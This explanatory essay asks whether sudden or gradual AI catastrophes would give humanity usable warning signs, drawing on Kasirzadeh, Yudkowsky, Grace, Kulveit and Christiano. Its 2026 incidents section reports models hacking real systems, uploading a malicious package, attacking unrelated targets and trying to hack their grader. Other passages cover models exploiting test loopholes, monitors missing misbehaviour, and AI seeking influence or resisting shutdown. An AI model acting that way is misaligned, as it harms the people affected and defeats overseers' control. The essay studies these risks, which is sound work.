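# Would a sudden or a gradual AI catastrophe give warning signs that humanity could act on?

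## What are the two kinds of catastrophe, and what makes a warning usable?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse of civilisation with no real chance of recovery also counts. The idea that machines could cause something like this is old. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned against giving machines purposes that differ from what people want. Most later writing on the subject concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would do that work better than people.

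Writers who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously disagree about whether it would be one sudden event or the result of smaller harms adding up over years. They therefore also disagree about how much warning people would get.

### Two hypotheses

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named these expectations in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that AI causes many smaller disruptions over a long period. Society survives each one but becomes less able to absorb the next, until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

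Kasirzadeh takes the decisive hypothesis to be the conventional view, and quotes Ord as an example. Ord uses the word catastrophe for "a single decisive event", not for a series of events that only together do great harm, and calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". But Ord's *The Precipice* also allows for slow cases, as shown by passages that Michael Aird collected in an overview of definitions for the research group Convergence Analysis. On climate change, Ord worries less that humanity will go extinct this century than that it will lock in a later disaster. He dates the catastrophe to the point when the disaster is locked in, so a decisive moment in his sense could pass without anyone noticing it.

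The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular, illustrates the decisive path. Someone gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. More computing power would help it do that, and so would preventing people from switching it off, so it pursues both. Each gain in computing power makes it better at getting more. Its reach extends to markets, factories and power grids, and people become less able to stop it. The trouble has a single source, spreads everywhere because modern infrastructure is densely connected, and accelerates from the start. Kasirzadeh contrasts the AI, which has no comparable limit, with predators in nature, whose numbers fall when prey runs short.

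On the accumulative path, many AI systems cause local harm, but none threatens the species by itself. The damage spreads within sectors (Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economy, politics and the military) and between sectors that depend on each other. For example, governments step up AI surveillance, citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken. As this continues over years, society becomes less able to correct itself, so a shock it would once have recovered from does lasting harm.

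### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh wrote a scenario set in 2040 to show how the pieces could fit together. It is called "perfect storm MISTER", after five background harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, in this story, AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. Deepfakes and personally tailored propaganda have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids and communications with growing skill. Small laboratories use AI to engineer deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies, where people who suspect someone is watching keep their opinions to themselves. Automated profiling unfairly singles some people out. Automation has eliminated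 nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to cooperate on restoring order. Small errors in AI systems, tolerable in calm conditions, grow worse in the turmoil and spread to health care and communications. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate a global response, regional conflicts turn into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

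This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to it, and the time axis in the accompanying diagram of the two paths has no units. The numbers for jobs and wealth are illustrative and do not come from a model. A story like this lets readers check whether each step follows from the one before.

The last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh raises the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the world is now much more interconnected. The example is COVID-19, which quickly grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is evidence of how fast a shock can spread, but it offers little evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the disruption passed.

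Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to an earlier part of the chain because every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse, as if a society could slide towards disaster without anyone reflecting on it and organising against it. Conflict and resistance have shaped earlier technologies, and the expectation of very advanced AI might cause upheaval before such AI exists, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The criticism fits the 2040 story better than the theory behind it. Kasirzadeh's diagram has a zigzag line that allows for partial recoveries, and even the story includes an attempted remedy, a universal basic income, which falls short because of political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the pushback would be, which depends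 a good deal on whether people get a warning they can use.

### A long approach and a sudden end

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, only the build-up is gradual. Economic damage, for example, has been growing since the late 2020s, but the collapse begins with a single attack. Kasirzadeh expects systems near a threshold to behave this way, and compares them to a glass that shatters under rising pressure. How long a danger takes to build is therefore separate from how fast the final event unfolds. Calling a catastrophe "sudden" or "gradual" describes only one of the two, and it is often unclear which.

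The literature has not settled on how to use "decisive" and "accumulative". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, applies "decisive" to systemic failures in which an identifiable incident pushes connected systems past a tipping point, even if the weakness built up beforehand, and reserves "accumulative" for the slow path to disempowerment. By that usage, Kasirzadeh's blackout would be decisive. Nuclear weapons have also served as examples of both categories. Kasirzadeh likens the steady growth of arsenals to the accumulative path. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), by Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, takes up the same distinction and gives nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk, because a few people with central control over the weapons could start one. These classifications are compatible,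 since the arsenals took decades to build but a war could be over in a day.

Gradual disempowerment is a variant that develops slowly and need not end suddenly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could replace people step by step in the economy, culture and the state until humans have irreversibly lost their influence over all three. In their account, this could happen without a leap in AI's abilities, a coordinated takeover or a triggering event.

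A longer approach to catastrophe gives more time for evidence to appear, but a fast end leaves people little they can do once it has started. In the 2040 scenario, people have years of evidence but almost no time to act after the grids fail.

### Three conditions for a usable warning

A warning sign is anything observable beforehand that makes a catastrophe more likely to be coming, whether or not anyone heeds it. Plenty of warning signs would be no help at all. For a warning to be usable, three conditions have to hold:

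1. Something is observable in advance.
2. The people able to act recognise what it means.
3. Action can still work.

Observation can fail because a system keeps working normally while it weakens. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which kept less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell past a tipping point. Vredenburgh concludes that a serious accident might well prompt a ban on dangerous AI where the risk is decisive, but that this is less likely for some accumulative risks, which produce no accident until late. The falling reserves could have been measured throughout, however. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants comparable tests of how vulnerable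 social systems are to AI.

The signs of a sudden catastrophe could be hidden in a similar way. Developers test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. These tests could reveal early signs, but a dangerous model could still pass them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

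People must also recognize a warning, and they can miss it when the evidence is visible but scattered. Kasirzadeh worries that researchers who study social harms and researchers who study catastrophes use different terms and methods, and that risks can build up unmonitored between their fields. In the 2040 story, people at first take the hacks of household devices for isolated incidents.

Whether caution seems warranted can also depend on how decisions are grouped. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, considers an official who follows the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that one should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. One more AI deployment adds hardly any danger and brings a real benefit, so the official approves it. But if asked to approve the whole series of deployments at once, the same official might well refuse.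 The principle does not settle whether to judge the deployments one at a time or together, so two officials could agree on every fact and every probability and still disagree about whether the moment for caution had come.

Slow harms are also harder to draw attention to. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people can more easily imagine and describe a specific catastrophic event than harms that accumulate through everyday use. But people may not agree beforehand even about an event they can easily imagine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, holds that AGI will come with no "fire alarm", a signal after which everyone knows that everyone knows it is time to act.

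The third condition may fail because the time for action can run out before the disaster is visible. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. That point may come years before AI is in charge of anything. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, and rival developers are about to build and release their own. The people in that position understand the warning but have too little time left to convince the rivals of the danger.

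The second and third conditions also conflict, because it takes time to establish what a sign means. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. If a catastrophe is sudden, there might be no conclusive evidence until it happens. A gradual one gives more time to find out, but it also weakens the institutions that would have to respond. In the 2040 scenario, distrust and economic strain weaken governments well before the grids fail, so a government that could have acted on a warning in 2030 might be unable to in 2039.

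## Does a sudden catastrophe come without a fire alarm?

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky addressed people who accepted that AGI might be dangerous but wanted to wait until it was closer before working on the danger. That plan depends on a future event that everyone would recognize as the signal to start, and Yudkowsky argued that no such event would happen before an AGI was running.

### The smoke experiment

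The essay draws on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned reported it only 10 percent of the time. In another version, all three people in the room were real participants, and three of the eight groups (38 percent) reported the smoke. The other five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each participant had independently had a lone student's 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, about 98 percent of groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25³).

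Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm while glancing at the others, and each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. He argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People can walk out without losing face because the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

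He suggests a way to check whether the same thing is happening with AGI. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, but finds this too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do. If acting then feels easier, their hesitation was mostly about other people rather than the evidence.

### Why the evidence stays arguable

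Yudkowsky grants that there may be "smoke" before AGI. He denies only that any of it will create common knowledge that it is time to act. He is also writing about how to tell that AGI is near, not whether existing AI systems misbehave.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. We can't infer from two famous misjudgements how often insiders are this wrong, but these examples illustrate Yudkowsky's point that "I don't see how to do it" feels much the same whether the breakthrough is two years away or fifty.

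Outsiders are even worse placed to predict a breakthrough, because the most knowledgeable people in a field determine when it comes, while everyone else judges by what they know. Fermi had changed his mind by the time his team built the first nuclear reactor, but physicists outside the project probably still thought one was decades away.

Researchers also tend to predict future progress from how hard their work is today, although their tools keep improving. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week. The most common answer was five years. A researcher who struggles with today's methods therefore knows little about what will be difficult five years from now.

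People can also disagree about what a milestone shows. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess could be won without general intelligence. Yudkowsky found AlphaGo's later success at the board game Go more telling, because its methods were more general, but a sceptic could still say that Go had turned out to be easy. Surveys have been inconclusive too. In one survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, some were asked when all occupations could be automated, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years. Others were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their forecast gave the same chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the respondents had no real model of progress. The questionnaire may explain some of the gap, since the first group had just estimated when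 several specific jobs could be automated, which could have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also makes the bolder claim that an institution incompetent enough to ignore an obvious danger will not become competent after the next shock, which he calls the law of continued failure. If he is right, even an accident that everyone could see would not lead to a good response.

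### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that even fires do not have fire alarms in Yudkowsky's sense. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a real alarm also sounds. The lone participant gets up to investigate, while the one surrounded by actors stays put. In a second film, people who hear an alarm wait for instructions, and leave readily once a person in a vest tells them to. The films show only a few people, so they don't establish how often alarms fail. But they count against the common-knowledge theory, because if people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't conclude that everyone else thinks it is fine to leave.

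Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is for more ordinary reasons. They wake people who are asleep, provide evidence that does not depend on one nervous person's judgement, and make a noise that is a good excuse to go outside. In a university dormitory, they also have the backing of authorities who will be angry with students who stay. Warnings can do these things to different degrees, and there have already been some such warnings about AI. A worried person in 2021 could point to the language model GPT-3, or to a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Concern about the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA grew in a similar way, as evidence accumulated and some people risked embarrassment by speaking up early.

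Grace's reply undermines the idea that people won't act unless an alarm goes off. It does not show that the signs of AGI will be clear, and she is agnostic about whether AGI will have an alarm. She also agrees that fear of looking foolish makes people less cautious than they should be, and admits that the gradual process by which they become more cautious "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". COVID-19, one of her examples of caution without an alarm, also shows how late caution can come. Whether people could act before a sudden catastrophe depends largely on whether they become cautious faster than the technology advances.

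### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

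The disclosure did not settle what had gone wrong. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar drew the same lesson as he had from an earlier break-in by an OpenAI test agent, which he had described as more about containment than about an attacker. *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an article by the analyst firm Constellation Research, asked whether the news was a real worry or marketing.

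In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that reading in September, in a longer assessment that also added a fourth incident. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the environment as simulated in its written reasoning.

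To test whether that belief explained the behaviour, Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript with different evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly in pursuit of its task.

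This was smoke of the kind Yudkowsky described, because even the company with the transcripts misread it at first. Anthropic's pre-release audits had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning, which the company tried out later, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases, but a system with reason to hide its aims could suppress such warning signs altogether.

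In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the result is little evidence of what they would do outside one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

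These incidents do not directly test Yudkowsky's claim, because they concern how AI systems behave, not how close AGI is. Amodei's other reason for alarm is more relevant. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Yudkowsky had expected the heads of major research groups to keep mocking fears of catastrophe until the end, but some of the people who know the technology best are now raising those fears themselves.

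### Attention, agreement and binding action

Public warnings about AI came in quick succession in 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety described a surge of public attention to the risk that month. Also in September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

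So there is plenty of attention, but much less consistent agreement on how to respond. The July letter asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, but as Fortune (2026) noted, it did not ask any company to slow down. Some signers went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

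The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is harder to solve than the problem in the smoke-filled room. A student who leaves first risks only embarrassment, and once everyone knows that leaving is acceptable, everyone can go. A laboratory that slows down first loses ground to its rivals, even if they all agree about the danger. Countries face the same problem, since American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Common knowledge of the risk would make a deal easier to negotiate, but the parties would still need a way to enforce it.

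Critics also distrust the people sounding the alarm. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should be left to regulate itself. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, has accused Amodei of "ridiculous fear mongering". Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Washington was losing patience with AI executives by October. The people best placed to notice warning signs have a commercial interest in how others respond to them, which gives everyone else a reason to discount what they say.

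President Donald Trump partly softened his position on AI. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any form of robust regulation, Bloomberg reported. This looks more like the gradual shift Grace described than a response to an alarm, and it has not led to binding federal rules for advanced AI.

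The US government had already taken one drastic step in June, before most of these warnings. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by switching them off for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models already on sale posed the same risk. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up only a voluntary framework for federal oversight, so there was no standing process for deciding when a model was too dangerous.

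The order shows that a government can act within days, without waiting for everyone to agree, which is evidence against the idea that nothing happens until an alarm rings. But the government was improvising, and the order targeted a disputed flaw in one company's product. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure predicts something like this, although a single episode is weak evidence for it.

### Deciding in advance

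If no alarm will come by itself, people can try to build one. Grace points out that real fire alarms are social inventions, because somebody decided long ago what everyone should do when the bell rings, and could do so without risk of looking frightened. A company or government could likewise commit now to slowing down under specified conditions, so that nobody has to persuade others from scratch when those conditions arrive.

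Amodei (2026) proposed rules of this kind on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei rejects a general pause and lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Under the pacing rule, a government agency could block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that this power would extend to training runs inside a company, even when no harm was imminent.

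The speed limit and the capability thresholds would both substitute for an alarm, but only the thresholds depend on a warning sign. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a new frontier model can be used to help improve later ones. It applies to every such model, so nobody has to notice a sign or agree on what it means. A threshold relies on a test result. It will fail if the test misses the danger, as Anthropic's audits did before the 2026 incidents, or if the agency hesitates to enforce it.

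Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that if anyone proposed a specific alarm, the next person would propose something completely different. This has happened with proposals for waiting periods. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends. This would also delay when AI systems could sabotage that research. OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that it names no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement.

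For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than Amodei recommends for everyone. He says the wait may grow, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is modest evidence for acting before an alarm, since the extra time was useful even though nothing had gone wrong.

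Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, and that by competing for the lead it pushes other companies to go faster too. A voluntary wait is also weak because the company can shorten it just when competition makes waiting hardest. A law would be harder to abandon, but Amodei's proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Senate Democrats are preparing AI legislation for January, when their party takes control of both houses of Congress, but any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature.

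## Would people notice a gradual loss of influence in time to reverse it?

A waiting period or a capability threshold applies to a particular model that a company is about to train or use. With gradual disempowerment, there might never be such an obvious time to intervene, because it could happen through many ordinary decisions to let AI do something that a person used to do, most of them individually sensible.

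### The boiling frog

Kasirzadeh, like many people who worry about a gradual loss of influence, uses the image of a frog that sits in slowly heating water until it dies. The image is inaccurate, since a frog that can get out normally does so as the water warms. It is also vague, because it covers at least three different failures.

If banks handed lending decisions to AI, people might fail to reverse the change for any of three reasons. They might not notice it, because the software approves small loans, then larger ones, and no single step looks alarming. Nobody could say when people stopped deciding who gets credit. Or everyone might see what is happening but be unable to coordinate. Each bank would rather keep its human loan officers, but one that does so alone has higher costs and loses customers. Or people might notice and agree to respond only after they have lost the means to do so,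 because the banks now earn their money from automated firms and can ignore human customers and staff.

Better measurement would help people who can't see the loss of influence. People who see it but can't stop competing need an enforceable agreement. Neither will help much once people have lost their bargaining power.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They point to deliberate pressure, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but think it may matter more that institutions can't function without people, though this is less visible. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Thousands of people work to supply a customer's coffee, and the customer has the money to buy it mainly because he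 or she does useful work too.

Governments also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who can refuse an order.

AI could remove this dependence in roughly the following steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
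2. Employers and workers see this coming and invest less in human skills, which makes AI harder to do without.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so what businesses produce depends less on what people want to buy.
4. Strikes lose force because AI can replace the strikers, and boycotts lose force because human customers matter less.
5. Governments get less of their revenue from workers and use AI for administration, policing and defence. Citizens can still vote, but a government that ignores them has less to fear.

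Nobody has to plan any of this, and every AI system involved could be doing just what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruined the people who held it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep one going without human believers. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it. This text entered the training data of later models, and some of those models will adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, though, and developers noticed and now usually adjust their public models to suppress it.

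A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money if schools get worse and workers become less productive. A general strike cuts off its revenue as well as services. If AI companies came to pay most of the tax instead, bad schools and strikes would barely affect the budget, and the finance minister would have more reason to worry about the companies' profits than about the population's skills or health.

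Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier" states, which live off income from oil or similar sources. Where people pay little tax, they take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The comparison could overstate the danger, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, so a government's source of income does not determine how it treats its citizens. But it could also understate the danger, because oil-rich governments still need human soldiers and clerks, whom AI might replace as well.

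Kulveit and colleagues object that taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them.

### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth, but their share of economic and political influence falls. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even though the economy is rich.

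Economic growth can hide a relative loss of influence. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy grows tenfold while household spending falls from 70 to 20 percent of it. Households would be spending nearly three times as much as before, and few would feel that anything was wrong, but four fifths of the economy would be doing something other than supplying them. Government might also seem to improve, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster services, while politicians increasingly relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

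Wages could be just as misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers who judged the danger by their pay would feel safest shortly before their wages collapsed.

Absolute disempowerment would be harder to miss. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and companies might stop making goods that only people need. An early sign could be rising prices for things that take a lot of resources to produce, even as entertainment became almost free. But housing and energy get more expensive for many reasons, so people could argue about the cause for years and might have little economic or political power left by the time they agreed.

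### "Wouldn't humans notice?"

Kulveit and colleagues raise this question and answer "Not necessarily", because pressures in one part of society spread to the others. If people try to protect their jobs through politics, the companies that profit from automation can spend money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they succeed, they become richer and can spend more. The tobacco industry lobbied governments and tried to shape public attitudes in this way for decades.

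Countermeasures can also weaken whatever people use to carry them out. To protect citizens from manipulative AI-made media, for example, a government would need more power over what they read and watch, which would make it harder for them to hold the government to account.

This argument addresses whether people would stop a gradual loss of influence more than whether they would notice it. It shows why one healthy institution may not be able to rescue the others, but not that people would be unaware of the problem. For example, people knew a great deal about the harm from smoking while tobacco companies were still fighting regulation.

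### When the numbers look good

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, argued in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that people might fail to notice a gradual loss of influence. The first of the essay's two parts describes civilisation "going out with a whimper".

Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test messages until it finds one that gets Bob to vote for Alice. It can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether he should, because it has no quick way to measure whether it has succeeded. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Police forces would get better at reducing reported crime and complaints, eventually by hiding failures and discouraging people from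 complaining. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into believing that they had some influence on the world.

For a while, people would spot these problems and choose better measures. Eventually this work would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to AI systems that were also pursuing something measurable. Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people would vaguely sense this and might demand reform without knowing what to change. Experts would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer and the trouble would look much like familiar corporate lobbying.

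Whether people would notice in time depends largely on how long they could keep correcting the measures, which Christiano does not estimate. For example, someone who distrusts police statistics can still survey victims. That check works until the people running the survey also depend on AI systems with a stake in the answer.

### When small failures stop

The scenario in the second part of the essay ends "with a bang". Training selects AI systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake will perform well because being useful is a good way to get influence. Tests for good behaviour may not weed it out, because it has a strong incentive to pass them. Christiano did not know how often such systems would arise, but thought it very plausible that they would arise by default.

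At first there would be occasional failures, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. People would understand the danger in general terms but not its size, and prevention would be expensive. They might therefore wait for a clear warning shot, a harmful incident short of catastrophe that shows how bad a worse one could be. But if they were good at fixing small failures, the medium-sized ones that could serve as warnings might never happen.

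Meanwhile, society would come to rely on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. From then on, the systems would have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off the first failures, which would worsen the crisis and cause more failures. Like Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, this one would build slowly and end suddenly, but afterwards people would also face AI systems trying to keep power. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

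Fixing small failures is dangerous if engineers only train a system not to misbehave where they can see it. The danger remains after the incidents stop, but from outside this would look like the same progress as removing the tendency that caused the failures, which does reduce the danger.

With cars and guns, people met weaker versions first and learned from harms they could manage. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview, Ord suggests that five years of AI progress in a single year could take away the chance to learn from such warning shots, which is another way to lose them.

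Warning shots have not disappeared so far. The 2026 break-ins were more than minor glitches, and they happened even though developers were already testing their models and correcting bad behaviour. Christiano himself has treated recent events as a warning.

### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano opened the first of his Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would be exceptionally high even if they did. He also saw a meaningful risk in the next 6 to 12 months, and said that the field had seen roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened.

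In September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, had estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. Those figures took everything into account, including the chance that developers slow down, whereas the coin flip assumes that they don't, so the difference between 15 and 50 percent doesn't measure how far he changed his mind in two months. A week after the first lecture, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he said the one-year risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This is not necessarily an increase, because 4 percent is arguably also closer to 10 than to 1 as a ratio. Christiano calls the September numbers subjective beliefs and does not claim to have a model behind them.

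By "takeover" he means that AI systems are in charge and nobody can stop them, not even an American president. The definition doesn't specify how quickly this happens, but one to three years would be very short for the slow erosion described in the first part of his 2019 essay. He had already written there that, with fast enough progress, failure would look more like the stereotype of a sudden takeover and might begin inside a single laboratory.

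More time might not make the situation clearer, either. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports another of Christiano's arguments from the lectures. If a government tried to shut down a hostile AI, the AI could recruit human allies and confuse the public about what was happening. Ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, a technology company or a government abusing its power. They could therefore know there was a crisis but disagree about whom to stop.

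### Protest against competition

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, leave out the organised resistance that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and union action by screenwriters. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

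Jedlička also questions whether disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds. European welfare states may also be better able to absorb job losses.

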